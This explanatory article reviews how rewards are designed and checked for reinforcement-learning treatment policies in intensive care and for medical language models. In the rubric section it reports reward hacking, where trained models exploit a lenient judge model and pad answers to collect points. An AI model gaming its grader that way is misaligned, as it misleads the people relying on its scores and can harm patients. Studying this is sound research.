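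Even the largest weight is hard to interpret. The text describes C₆ as a cost of staying on the ventilator, but the printed formula adds it to the reward. If the formula is correct as printed, the result would mean that doctors value keeping patients on ventilators.

The 99.7% agreement on ventilation is also less impressive than it looks. The test patients had about 1,000 ten-minute steps each, and the state includes whether the patient is on a ventilator. If a patient's status changes twice during the stay, a rule that always leaves the ventilator as it is, and so never takes anyone off it, will agree with the doctors 99.8% of the time.

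More records would not fully solve the problem. A reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good, so it is consistent with any decisions. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so we could not tell from perfect doctors' decisions whether their reward included shaping. Different aims can also lead to the same decisions. For example, doctors in a unit that is always full might take patients off ventilators promptly to prevent pneumonia or to free beds.

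Rewards that explain doctors' past decisions equally well can lead to different recommendations when they are used to find better treatments or to treat patients in new circumstances. Those uses are the reason for learning a reward instead of simply imitating the doctors. A hospital that only wants to predict its doctors' decisions can ignore this problem.

### Why copying doctors limits improvement

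Inverse reinforcement learning treats common practice as evidence of what is good for patients. For example, an algorithm trained on records from the years after the Belgian insulin trial would have inferred that near-normal glucose was valuable and recommended it as a target, even though that target had more deaths in NICE-SUGAR. More records of the same practice would have strengthened the inference.

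The method can correct occasional lapses. If doctors choose the better dose for 80% of similar patients, the learned policy can choose it for all of them. The method can't correct a mistake that most doctors make, and correcting one would count as an error if the policy were judged by its agreement with doctors.

A learned policy can even agree with clinicians more often where treatment went badly. Yu and colleagues' policy matched 44.5% of sedation decisions for patients who needed a breathing tube only once and passed their breathing trials, but 63.4% for patients who needed one more than once, which the researchers treat as a sign of wrong decisions. They also excluded patients who were not successfully discharged, so the algorithm did not learn from treatment that ended in death.

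### Learning from comparisons

It is often easier to judge treatment than to choose it. In preference learning, a judge looks at two courses of treatment and picks the better one, and an algorithm looks for a reward that agrees with these choices. Most versions use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the returns of the two courses, the probability that the judge prefers A is

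$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Suppose the current reward gives A a return of 1 and B a return of 2. The formula predicts that the judge will pick A only 27% of the time. If the judge picks A, training raises the rewards along A's course and lowers those along B's. Once the returns are 2 for A and 1 for B, the predicted probability is 73%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the returns, so returns of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

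A judge can say which of two courses was less bad even if neither patient was treated well, so learning from comparisons doesn't require assuming that doctors act almost perfectly. The method for repairing rewards in the diabetes simulator also used comparisons, but made them with a formula. Real doctors have little time to compare thousands of courses, so researchers have looked for judgments that doctors have already written down.

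### Grading discharge summaries

When a patient leaves hospital or dies, a doctor writes a discharge summary describing the illness, the treatment and the outcome. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, had a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read the summaries for 25,370 intensive-care stays with sepsis in MIMIC-IV. It graded each course from 1 to 5:

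- 1: death after a rapid collapse that treatment might have prevented
- 2: death after a long or largely irreversible decline
- 3: survival with severe lasting problems
- 4: survival with partial recovery
- 5: survival with good recovery

Three clinicians independently graded 150 of the summaries. The language model gave the same grade as a clinician 72% of the time, and two clinicians agreed with each other 74% of the time. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.910 between the model and clinicians and 0.917 between clinicians. The model therefore agreed with clinicians about as closely as they agreed with each other, although part of the task is easy because a summary normally makes clear whether the patient died.

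Tan and colleagues paired courses with different grades and trained a neural network to give the higher-graded course the higher return. The network calculates a reward for each four-hour step from the patient's state and the doses of fluid and vasopressor. Pairs get more weight when the grades are further apart and when the summaries contain more information about sepsis treatment. If the summaries are equally informative, a pair graded 5 and 1 has four times the weight of a pair graded 5 and 4.

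The learned reward contains information about recovery. Its total over a stay had a rank correlation of 0.59 with how independent the patient was at discharge, compared with 0.41 for a reward based on survival alone. Some of this correlation is built in, because the language model had read where each patient went after discharge. When the researchers shuffled the grades among patients and retrained, the correlations with outcomes nearly disappeared.

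It is much harder to tell whether the reward produces better treatment. Because each policy had its own reward, Tan and colleagues measured how far the doctors' doses were from each policy's recommendations instead of comparing estimated returns. They then related this distance to outcomes, adjusting for age, SOFA and other signs of severity. The table shows how outcomes differed for each additional standard deviation of distance.

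| Policy's reward | Odds of death | Days without organ support, out of 7 | Hours until shock ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | × 1.62 | −0.84 | +7.8 |
| Survival only | × 1.65 | −0.62 | +5.1 |
| SOFA, lactate and survival | × 1.65 | −0.64 | +5.4 |
| None (random doses) | × 0.99 | +0.21 | −4.2 |

The policy based on the summaries did about as well as the others for deaths. Departing from it was associated with worse recovery than departing from the other policies. The same pattern appeared in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, with smaller differences.

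The recovery results are flawed, however, because both measures count time on vasopressors against the patient. If a policy recommends low doses, patients who received high doses will be far from its advice and, by definition, recover more slowly. The summary-based policy probably does recommend low doses, since each standard deviation of distance from it was associated with 61 mL more fluid per step, compared with 18 mL for the survival policy.

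The method can produce such associations even with a random policy, which uses no medical knowledge. Patients whose doses were further from random ones spent more days without organ support, and their shock ended 4.2 hours sooner. This is probably because many patients with mild illness received no drugs, which is far from a typical random dose. Tan and colleagues describe these results as weak or inconsistent, and stress that none of their analyses can show cause and effect.

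### What notes written afterwards can teach

A reward learned from discharge summaries can distinguish good recoveries from poor ones, which a reward for survival alone cannot do. The summaries are needed only for training, so a hospital could use the resulting policy at the bedside before the patient's summary is written.

The grades are much less useful for deciding which doses were right. Each grade covers the whole hospital stay, while the treatment record covers at most 72 hours of it. One man in the study needed norepinephrine only briefly, had two stents placed in his heart and went home. He got a 4, apparently because of his chronic heart failure. No dose of fluid during those hours could have cured that, but the network still has to be fitted to his grade using his states and doses.

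The author of a summary also knows the outcome. An aggressive dose may look timely if the patient recovered and futile if they died, even if it was equally reasonable in both cases. The language model's instructions reinforce this by including "timely and effective" treatment in the criteria for the top grade.

Like other systems trained on hospital records, the network can also wrongly attribute the effects of severe illness to the vasopressors used to treat it. The learned reward penalised higher doses in mildly ill patients, which may be good medicine but could also come from this bias. Comparing only patients who were equally ill on arrival would reduce the problem. Daily notes, which Tan and colleagues suggest for future work, would reduce the influence of hindsight because doctors write them before they know the outcome.

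The two grades for death separate a preventable collapse from an inevitable decline, which makes sense when reviewing the quality of care. Used as a reward, however, they give a system more credit for a slow death than for a sudden one, which few patients would want.

### Rewards written by a language model

*medR* uses a language model to write the reward itself, as computer code. The model receives statistics about each variable and picks the most important measures, which clinicians then check. It writes 20 candidate reward functions, and a selection procedure chooses among them. Each has the form

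$$R = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}, t+1) - \Phi(s_t, t) - \lambda\, C(a_t)$$

The potential Φ contains two of the three components. "Survival" scores how close each measure is to normal, and "confidence" reduces the weight of old readings. Φ also shrinks over time to discourage long stays. The third component, "competence", is the treatment cost C, which rises with the dose.

In a printed example for sepsis, a mean arterial pressure of 75 mmHg scores 1 and a pressure of 57 scores 0.61. A six-hour-old reading has 37% of the weight of a new one. The whole potential, which can't exceed 1, halves every 48 hours. The penalty for each drug is 0.0625 an hour at its lowest dose and 0.25 at its highest.

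#### What remains after the terms cancel

The changes in potential cancel over a course of treatment, as they do in shaping. For a course of T steps, the return is

$$\gamma^T \Phi(s_T, T) - \Phi(s_0, 0) - \lambda \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t C(a_t)$$

The starting potential is the same whatever the policy does, so the policy can change the return only through the patient's condition at the end of the record and the cost of treatment. An hour of dangerously low blood pressure therefore does not lower the return if the patient recovers before the record ends.

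The time decay gives the final condition very little weight. With hourly steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a perfect final state after 72 hours adds only 0.99⁷² × 0.5^(72/48), or about 0.17, to the return. Giving one drug at its lowest dose from the start subtracts 0.19 over three hours and 1.34 over 24 hours. In this example, the highest return usually comes from giving no drugs, even to patients who would die without them.

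Early death can raise the score because the final potential is multiplied by 0.56 if the record ends at hour 24, but by only 0.17 if it ends at hour 72. A patient who dies at hour 24 with a potential of 0.31 therefore earns as much from the final state as one who reaches hour 72 in perfect condition. *medR* presents the decay as an incentive for quick recovery, but the reward has no term for death to distinguish it from recovery.

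Setting the final potential to zero, as the shaping theorem requires, would make things worse, because the comparison between policies would then depend only on the penalty for treatment and not on physiology.

The trained sepsis policy still treated patients, probably because its learning algorithm allows only actions similar to the doctors'. Other candidate functions may also use different scales. But the policies tended to recommend lower doses than policies trained on hand-written rewards, as expected from this arithmetic.

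#### How the functions are chosen and scored

The selection procedure scores each candidate on three correlations, calculated from patients whom doctors treated:

- **Survival:** whether total reward is higher for patients who lived and whose SOFA score stayed close to its starting value.
- **Confidence:** whether total reward is lower for patients with older readings.
- **Competence:** whether total reward is higher when measures moved towards normal at low doses.

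Leaving death out of the reward therefore doesn't remove the need to choose an outcome, because survival and SOFA are still used to select the reward. The survival formula, as printed, also oddly gives credit only while SOFA is less than 2 points from its starting value in either direction, so a patient who stays at 12 gets full credit and one who improves from 12 to 4 loses it.

*medR* reports scores 77.3% better than the clinicians' for sepsis, 66.7% for ventilation and 60.3% for dialysis. These are off-policy estimates under a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, and the study does not show how this score relates to lives saved. Much simpler rewards did almost as well on two of the tasks. By the same calculation, a reward based only on SOFA improved on the clinicians by 76% in sepsis, and one based only on survival by 60% in dialysis. *medR*'s lead was clearer in ventilation,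 where the best hand-written reward reached 57%.

### Rubrics for medical language models

Since 2025, researchers have also used rubrics as rewards to train language models that answer health questions. A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer in plain language, each worth some number of points. The best-known collection is HealthBench, which has 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by 262 physicians. Answering health questions differs from dosing because the model is usually rewarded for a single answer, and nobody observes what happens to the patient afterwards.

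A second language model acts as judge and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. If sᵢ is 1 when the answer meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is its number of points, the usual reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

with results outside the range from 0 to 1 cut off. In a common training method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

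*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about chest pain. An answer gets 2 points for advising immediate emergency evaluation, 2 for mentioning emergency services and 1 for listing warning signs. An answer that meets only the first two criteria scores 4 out of 5, or 0.8.

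Their example also shows how easily a rubric can go wrong. Its last criterion, worth −2 points, is "Avoids providing unsafe medication instructions". If this is read literally, a safe answer meets the criterion and drops to 0.4, while an answer with dangerous instructions keeps its 0.8.

Physicians' time is the main obstacle to writing a rubric for every question. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) trained some models directly on HealthBench's physician-written criteria. They trained others on 29 general principles distilled from those criteria, such as not inventing test results, and report competitive results at much lower cost. On questions about health data, a small model scored 0.345 when the researchers applied only the principles relevant to each question and 0.051 when they applied all 29.

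Others have language models write the criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) generated 7 to 20 criteria for each question from reference answers. *ConRub-Med* (2026) kept only criteria that three different models supported, and two medical experts rated these as more clinically relevant than criteria from a single model.

Training on such rubrics can improve answers by physicians' standards. Ahmadi and colleagues used model-written criteria to train a model that runs on a single workstation, then tested it on 500 heart-related HealthBench questions. Its accuracy against the physicians' criteria rose from 0.362 to 0.502. A clinician who reviewed its answers found 61% acceptable and fewer than 2% unsafe.

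#### When the judge is too generous

Models also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes during training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with a weak judge and checked its decisions against three stronger judges. All three stronger judges rejected 39% of the medical criteria that the weak judge newly accepted early in training, and 65% of those it newly accepted by the end. With a better training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

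The judges' most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. They also assumed that an answer made points it never stated. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls a similar failure "Vacuous Credit", where a judge gives a high score although the required information or action is missing.

Some problems remained even with a better judge. Mahmoud and colleagues also had strong judges compare answers without a rubric, and these judges preferred the answers the model gave before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most rubric criteria give points for including something, so a model can raise its score by adding more.

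#### When minor points outweigh the main one

Adding up points can favor the worse answer even when the judge scores every criterion correctly. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth 1 point each, and one of them is telling the patient to go to hospital now. An answer that gives this advice and meets five other criteria scores 0.6, while one that omits it but meets the other nine scores 0.9.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the effect by training a small model on medical rubrics and scoring it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the detailed criteria for each question, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the consensus criteria, which physicians had agreed on and which focus on whether the answer gets the main decision right. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria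 for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in a long text. Shortening answers by 42% did not improve the consensus score, so length was not the whole cause.

The study's remedy is to group related criteria and give points only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. If an answer has an 80% chance of meeting each of three criteria independently, it earns 80% of their points on average under the usual sum, but only 51% when it must meet all three. A model trained this way scored 35.0 on the detailed criteria and 36.8 on the consensus ones. Both scores are better than those from ordinary rubric training, but the consensus score is still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Points still add up across groups, so an answer can miss the group that contains the urgent referral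 and make up the lost points in other groups.

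## Checking a reward and its policy before patients depend on them

Researchers usually test a treatment policy by off-policy evaluation, which estimates how much reward the policy would have earned. If they use the same reward the policy was trained on, they can't tell from the test that the reward is wrong. For the woman with cold fingers, a reward for keeping blood pressure at 65 or above gave the harmful higher dose a value of 4.8 and the lower dose a value of 1.6. With unlimited records, off-policy evaluation would produce exactly those figures and rank the harmful dose first.

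The estimates can also mislead when the reward is sound. Importance weighting can leave a few patients with most of the weight. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_n \rho_n\right)^2}{\sum_n \rho_n^2}$$

where ρₙ is the weight of patient n. Suppose that out of 100 patients, 90 have a weight of 0, nine have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 11. The effective sample size is 20² ÷ 130, so the estimate is about as reliable as one from three patients.

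Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) point out in *Trajectory Inspection* that, in some sepsis studies, a policy of never giving drugs had a high estimated value under the same methods researchers use to justify learned policies. That estimate relies on patients who received no drugs, most of whom were only mildly ill.

Zhao recommends using at least two kinds of estimator and treating any disagreement between them as a finding. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the estimators use the same records and the same reward, and often make the same assumptions.

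### Scoring a policy with other rewards

One check that takes little work is to score a finished policy with rewards it was not trained on. Dutch researchers did this for a system that set ventilators for Covid-19 patients, choosing the oxygen concentration and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. According to the study's supplement, *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*, the reward had an hourly part for oxygenation and wasted ventilation, and a final part for survival, speed of discharge and whether the patient went home. The researchers weighted the hourly part by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 or 8.

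The researchers trained 69,120 models using records of 1,118 admissions and derived two policies from each. Of these 138,240 policies, 17,182 did well in the first evaluation. They then scored those 17,182 under the other five weights, and only 9,635 (56%) still did well. A hospital that relied on the usual test could have chosen any of the 7,547 that did not.

A policy can also fail this check because the alternative reward is unreasonable. The Dutch reward subtracts 300 points for a death in intensive care within 72 hours and adds 3 points, before weighting, for each hour of good oxygenation. Ignoring discounting, offsetting the death takes 400 hours of good oxygenation at a weight of 0.25, but only 12.5 hours at a weight of 8. Few doctors would accept the trade-off at a weight of 8, so a policy that scores badly there may still be a good one.

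Changing the weights can't reveal an error that every version of the reward shares. As printed, the Dutch formula subtracts a point when a patient's low oxygen ratio improves by more than 20% and adds a point when it worsens by more than 20%, so the signs look reversed. This may be only a misprint, but if the code had the same error, all six versions would contain it.

### Choosing rewards that the records can evaluate

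Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, approach the problem from the other end. They ask which rewards lead to policies that existing records can evaluate. They call a reward admissible if the policy it produces meets two conditions:

$$\frac{1}{\Delta_c} \le \frac{V_{\text{doctors}}}{V_{\text{new}}} \le \Delta_c, \qquad V_{\text{lower}} \ge (1 - \Delta_e)\, V_{\text{new}}$$

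Here V is the estimated value under the reward being checked, and V_lower is a lower confidence limit on the new policy's value. The designer chooses the two thresholds. Prasad and colleagues used 1.8 and 0.4 for ventilation. With those thresholds, if the doctors' treatment has an estimated value of 50, the new policy's must be between 28 and 90. If the new policy's estimated value is 80, its lower limit must be at least 48.

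The first condition rules out policies that seem to do far better than doctors, as well as those that do far worse. Prasad and colleagues reason that when a policy differs sharply from what experts do, the designer has probably left something out of the reward.

They applied the method to deciding when to take patients off a ventilator, using 6,883 admissions from MIMIC-III. The reward combined penalties for long ventilation, for reinserting the breathing tube, and for abnormal vital signs off the ventilator. An algorithm started from a designer's weights and searched for admissible weights close to them.

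| What the designer penalised | Adjusted weights (long ventilation, tube put back, abnormal signs) | Effective sample size before | Effective sample size after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long ventilation only | 0.72, 0.14, 0.14 | 8 | 14 |
| Putting the tube back only | −0.07, 0.77, 0.16 | 304 | 352 |
| Abnormal signs only | 0.15, −0.21, 0.66 | 32 | 37 |
| All three equally | 0.24, 0.51, 0.25 | 16 | 33 |

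The first adjustment makes sense because penalising only long ventilation would encourage doctors to remove tubes too early, and the adjusted reward penalises that too. But in the third row, the penalty for putting the tube back has a negative weight, so it becomes a bonus. Researchers can evaluate the resulting policy slightly better from the records, although no doctor would want to reward a failed attempt to take a patient off the ventilator.

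The method also builds doctors' habits into the reward. Prasad and colleagues found that the admissible weights tended to favour keeping patients on the ventilator longer, which they thought probably reflected the bias of the doctors in the records. They also say that this caution prolongs stays in intensive care and raises costs.

### Reading simulated patient courses

Ji and colleagues wanted clinicians to see what a policy would do to particular patients. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and looked for cases where it recommended unusually aggressive treatment or predicted a surprisingly good outcome. For each case, they simulated five courses of treatment using the transition probabilities the system had learned, then compared the simulations with the patient's medical notes.

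One patient was a woman recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Doctors most often gave patients in her state about 30 mL of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor, which would probably have raised her risk of fluid in the lungs. In most of the simulated courses, she left intensive care while still on the vasopressor, although doctors would normally take a patient off it and monitor her before she left.

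The recommendation came from only six patients in the training data who had received the aggressive treatment in that state, all of whom survived. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 148 survived (92%). If the aggressive treatment made no difference, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time.

This pattern was common. Ji and colleagues looked at the 100 states in which doctors chose the recommended treatment least often. In 99 of them, the doctors' most common choice included no vasopressor, but the policy recommended one in 87. Together these states made up about a quarter of the training data.

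The second patient had advanced lung cancer and pneumonia. In all five simulations he was alive after 90 days, though the policy controlled only his fluids and vasopressors, which could not have cured either disease. In reality, he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment, and he died soon afterwards. The reward depended only on survival, even if his doctors had already begun to aim for comfort.

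The review also found a fault in the reward's timing. The code cuts each record off after 20 steps and then gives the +100 or −100, as if the patient had left intensive care at that moment. Many patients were still in intensive care, some of them on vasopressors. Since the system's input doesn't include the step number, it learned that a patient on vasopressors might leave alive at any time. Among courses that ended in survival, 4.9% of the recorded ones ended with the patient on a vasopressor, compared with 52.8% of the simulated ones.

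A doctor could not have found this fault by reading "+100 for survival at 90 days". But reviewers can only catch behaviour that looks wrong to them. Before NICE-SUGAR, they would probably have approved of a policy that kept glucose close to normal. Ji and colleagues also chose cases that looked suspicious, so the two patients don't show how often the policy would do harm.

### Defining hazards in advance

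Clinicians can also agree on what is dangerous before they see any recommendations. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, using expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazards. Two involve central venous pressure (CVP), a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

| Hazard | Patient's condition | Dangerous choice | How often doctors made it |
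|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 53.7% |
| Too much vasopressor | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 µg/kg/min | 2.5% |
| Untreated low volume | Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, CVP of 5 or less | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Too much fluid | Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, CVP of 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid retained | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 37.4% |

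Across 984,269 decision points, doctors made 21,489 of these dangerous choices (2.2%) and the original AI Clinician made 20,079. Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a 30-point penalty for each dangerous choice, a figure they reached by trial and error. The retrained system made 18,929 dangerous choices (1.9%).

That is a small improvement for such a large penalty. If survival still earned +100 and death −100, a 30-point penalty would offset a gain of 15 percentage points in survival, ignoring discounting. The improvement may be small because the system gives the same advice to everyone in a state, and a state can include patients with pressures above and below 55. Software that checked each patient's readings and blocked the dangerous options would have reduced the count to zero.

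The penalty could do harm if some of these choices were reasonable. Doctors left a pressure below 55 untreated more than half the time, mostly in patients with lower SOFA scores and lactate. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and that the data probably included some dying patients. The retrained system recommended more low-dose vasopressors, but the study did not assess whether patients who received the "safe" choices did better.

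Off-policy evaluation gave the original policy a value of 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the doctors 0. With rewards of +100 and −100, a value of 99.5 would mean almost nobody died, and 0 would mean about half of the doctors' patients died. Among the sepsis patients Shirali and colleagues took from the same database, 23.5% died within 90 days. Festor and colleagues note that these values depend directly on the reward, but that can't explain figures so far from the recorded death rate.

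### OVISS and agreement with a rule

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), trained a system to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin in patients already on norepinephrine. It compared the policy's advice with actual deaths, so the result doesn't depend on adding up reward points. The reward, which Zou and colleagues later reused, subtracts 20 points for death and gives 1 point for each hour alive, 3 for a fall in SOFA, and 1 each for improvements in lactate, blood pressure and norepinephrine. According to The Bottom Line's critical review, *OVISS*, the points for SOFA and lactate depend on changes over the next six hours, and those for blood pressure and norepinephrine on changes over the next four.

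The Bottom Line points out that a patient who moves to a ward after 24 hours gets the same score for staying alive as one who dies in intensive care after 44 hours. It also warns that looking several hours ahead counts some improvements more than once. If the system checks SOFA every hour, a single lasting drop in the score appears in six consecutive checks and earns 18 points, almost as many as the penalty for a death.

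This could give vasopressin an unfair advantage, because the original SOFA score counts norepinephrine but not vasopressin. Suppose vasopressin allows a doctor to reduce norepinephrine from 0.15 to 0.08 µg/kg/min. The patient needs as much support as before, but her circulation score falls from 4 to 3. That fall earns 18 points, and the lower norepinephrine dose earns up to 4 more. Ignoring discounting, replacing some norepinephrine with vasopressin can therefore earn enough reward to offset a death.

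Kalimouttou and colleagues trained the system on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, then tested it on 628 more patients from those hospitals and 10,217 from 227 others. In the outside hospitals, doctors started vasopressin in 31% of patients, while 87% would have received it under the system's recommendations, usually starting when their norepinephrine dose was lower. When a doctor's hourly decision matched the system's recommendation, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 0.81 times the odds when it didn't (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

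Patients were not assigned to the rule in a trial. Doctors had their own reasons for starting or withholding vasopressin, and some of those reasons may also have affected survival. The records did not include the source of the infection or when doctors controlled it, for example by draining an abscess. If teams that did this quickly also tended to start vasopressin early, the rule would look better than it was.

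The researchers calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be, using a measure called the E-value:

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}$$

RR is the risk ratio, inverted if it is below 1. Since death was common in these patients, the usual approximation is the square root of the odds ratio. This gives an RR of √(1 ÷ 0.81) ≈ 1.11 and an E-value of 1.46. A hidden factor that raised both the chance of disagreeing with the rule and the risk of death by 46% could explain the whole result. By the same calculation, 27% would be enough to bring the confidence interval up to 1, and neither effect is large in patients this ill.

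Kalimouttou and colleagues also looked for signs of bias. Agreement with the rule had no significant association with whether death fell in an odd or even hour, an outcome it couldn't plausibly affect. Starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after the onset of shock had no significant association with mortality either. These checks are useful, but they can't rule out bias from a factor such as the timing of drainage.

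The result also depended on the reward and other design choices. The association with mortality was no longer statistically significant when the researchers gave every reward component equal weight, used two-hour steps, or used a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99. As with the sepsis policies that Lu and colleagues tested, a hospital would need some reason to prefer one set of choices over the others.

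In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical care physician Natalie Achamallah said the study supports starting vasopressin early, as guidelines already suggest, but does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The Bottom Line notes that previous randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths. A trial of the OVISS rule would have to randomise patients to the rule's timing or to usual care.

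### Trials with patients

Some insulin-dosing systems have been tested on patients. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained a system on the records of 12,981 hospital patients, combining reinforcement learning with imitation of doctors' doses. They then used it to treat 16 patients, whose average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL). None had a severe episode of low glucose. The trial had no comparison group, and glucose often improves when people with poorly controlled diabetes are in hospital and have their insulin adjusted.

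Some of the same researchers later ran a randomised trial, reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025). It assigned 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals to insulin doses recommended by an AI system or chosen by senior doctors. The paper doesn't describe the system as reinforcement learning, so the trial is only indirect evidence about reward-trained policies. Over five days, glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 76.4% of the time with the AI system and 73.6% with the doctors. The difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0) met the trial's standard for the AI system being no worse than the doctors.

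The outcome is very close to what Wang and colleagues' system was trained to achieve. In their records, its estimated total reward correlated (0.80) with the share of glucose readings in the same range. Unlike off-policy evaluation, a trial that measures glucose can show that a dosing system controls glucose in real patients. Such a trial can't, however, show whether controlling glucose this way helps them live longer or protects their eyes and kidneys. There is less reason to worry here than with the tight target in NICE-SUGAR, since the range is much wider and the patients were not critically ill. But five days is too short to measure those long-term effects.

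*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reviews randomised trials of a wider range of AI-assisted insulin systems. It too describes mainly glucose and safety outcomes. Zhao finds a similar problem in mobile health, where studies often randomise messages or coaching but usually measure immediate changes in behaviour instead of lasting health.

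*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* concludes that most evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment for sepsis is still retrospective. The AI Clinician's designers reported in 2023 that a prospective evaluation was under way.

### What doctors do with the advice

In most proposed uses, a doctor would see the recommendation and decide whether to follow it. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested how much such advice changes prescriptions. On a computer, 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed fluid and vasopressors for 16 patient cases. For each case, the doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI Clinician's dose, or that dose with a list of the patient features that had influenced it most.

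The AI's advice shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 mL an hour compared with no advice, a significant change. Seeing other doctors' doses shifted them by 70 mL an hour, which was not significant. Adding an explanation to the AI's advice made almost no difference (85 mL an hour). Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow the advice, nor were those with a more favourable attitude to AI.

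None of this shows that doctors can recognise a bad reward. The explanations listed patient features, which could help a doctor judge whether the system had taken something important into account. They didn't include the aim of the dose or what the reward left out. Some doctors did object that the listed features were physiologically implausible. Nagendran and colleagues also cite a study of a skin problem in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice. Sepsis doses are harder to judge, because nobody knows the right dose for a particular patient.

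Doctors may be more open to AI advice when they have less to check it against. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians who discussed a sepsis case were sceptical of AI for the first dose of fluid and for choosing antibiotics in a simple case, where they had protocols to follow. They were more receptive to advice about later fluids and the choice of vasopressor. Five people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the AI Clinician and OVISS both deal with the kind of decision on which these clinicians were more receptive.

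High acceptance is also hard to interpret. In the insulin trial, doctors adopted 752 of 760 recommendations (98.9%). The doses may have been good, or the doctors may have seen no reason to change small adjustments. To find out whether acceptance depends on the reward, researchers could train two systems on the same records, one with a known fault in its reward, and show doctors advice from both without identifying the system. The test should focus on patients for whom the two systems disagree, because identical advice can't show whether the fault affects acceptance.

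### The evidence ladder

Zhao's *Evidence Ladder* arranges these kinds of checks in six rungs. The higher rungs depend on the lower ones and don't replace them.

| Rung | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the decision problem make clinical sense? | Reasons for the states, actions and reward, reviewed by the people affected |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Checks for rare treatments, missing data and hidden differences between patients |
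| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Several off-policy estimates, with their uncertainty, compared with simple alternatives |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Tests on patient subgroups, under changed conditions and in worst cases |
| Prospective study | Does it help in practice? | Silent trials, randomised studies, controlled introduction |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring, repeated audits, plans for responding to changes |

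In a silent trial, the system makes recommendations for current patients but nobody acts on them. This can show whether the advice arrives in time and how often it differs from what doctors do, but not whether it would help. Zhao also wants each study to publish an "evidence card" with the highest rung it has reached, every part of the reward and its size, and the policies the researchers rejected. The record of rejected policies matters when researchers choose from 138,240 policies, because some will score well by luck.

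A wrong reward could still reach the upper rungs of the proposed ladder. For example, a system rewarded for glucose control could pass a randomised trial that measured only glucose. Zhao partly addresses this by asking researchers who use a surrogate to explain the evidence linking it to patient benefit. A stricter rule would require the trial to measure at least one outcome that matters to patients and isn't in the reward. For a sepsis system rewarded for survival, that could be whether survivors can live independently six months later.

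Checking also has to continue once a hospital starts using a system. Doctors will follow some recommendations and ignore others, so patients will receive a mixture of the learned policy and the doctors' own. Earlier tests on records won't have evaluated that mixture. Zhao recommends recording when doctors override the advice and checking whether the advice changes the data used for later training. If doctors accept nearly all of it, a hospital that retrains the system on its own records will be training it largely on its own past advice, and close agreement with those records will be little evidence that the advice was good.
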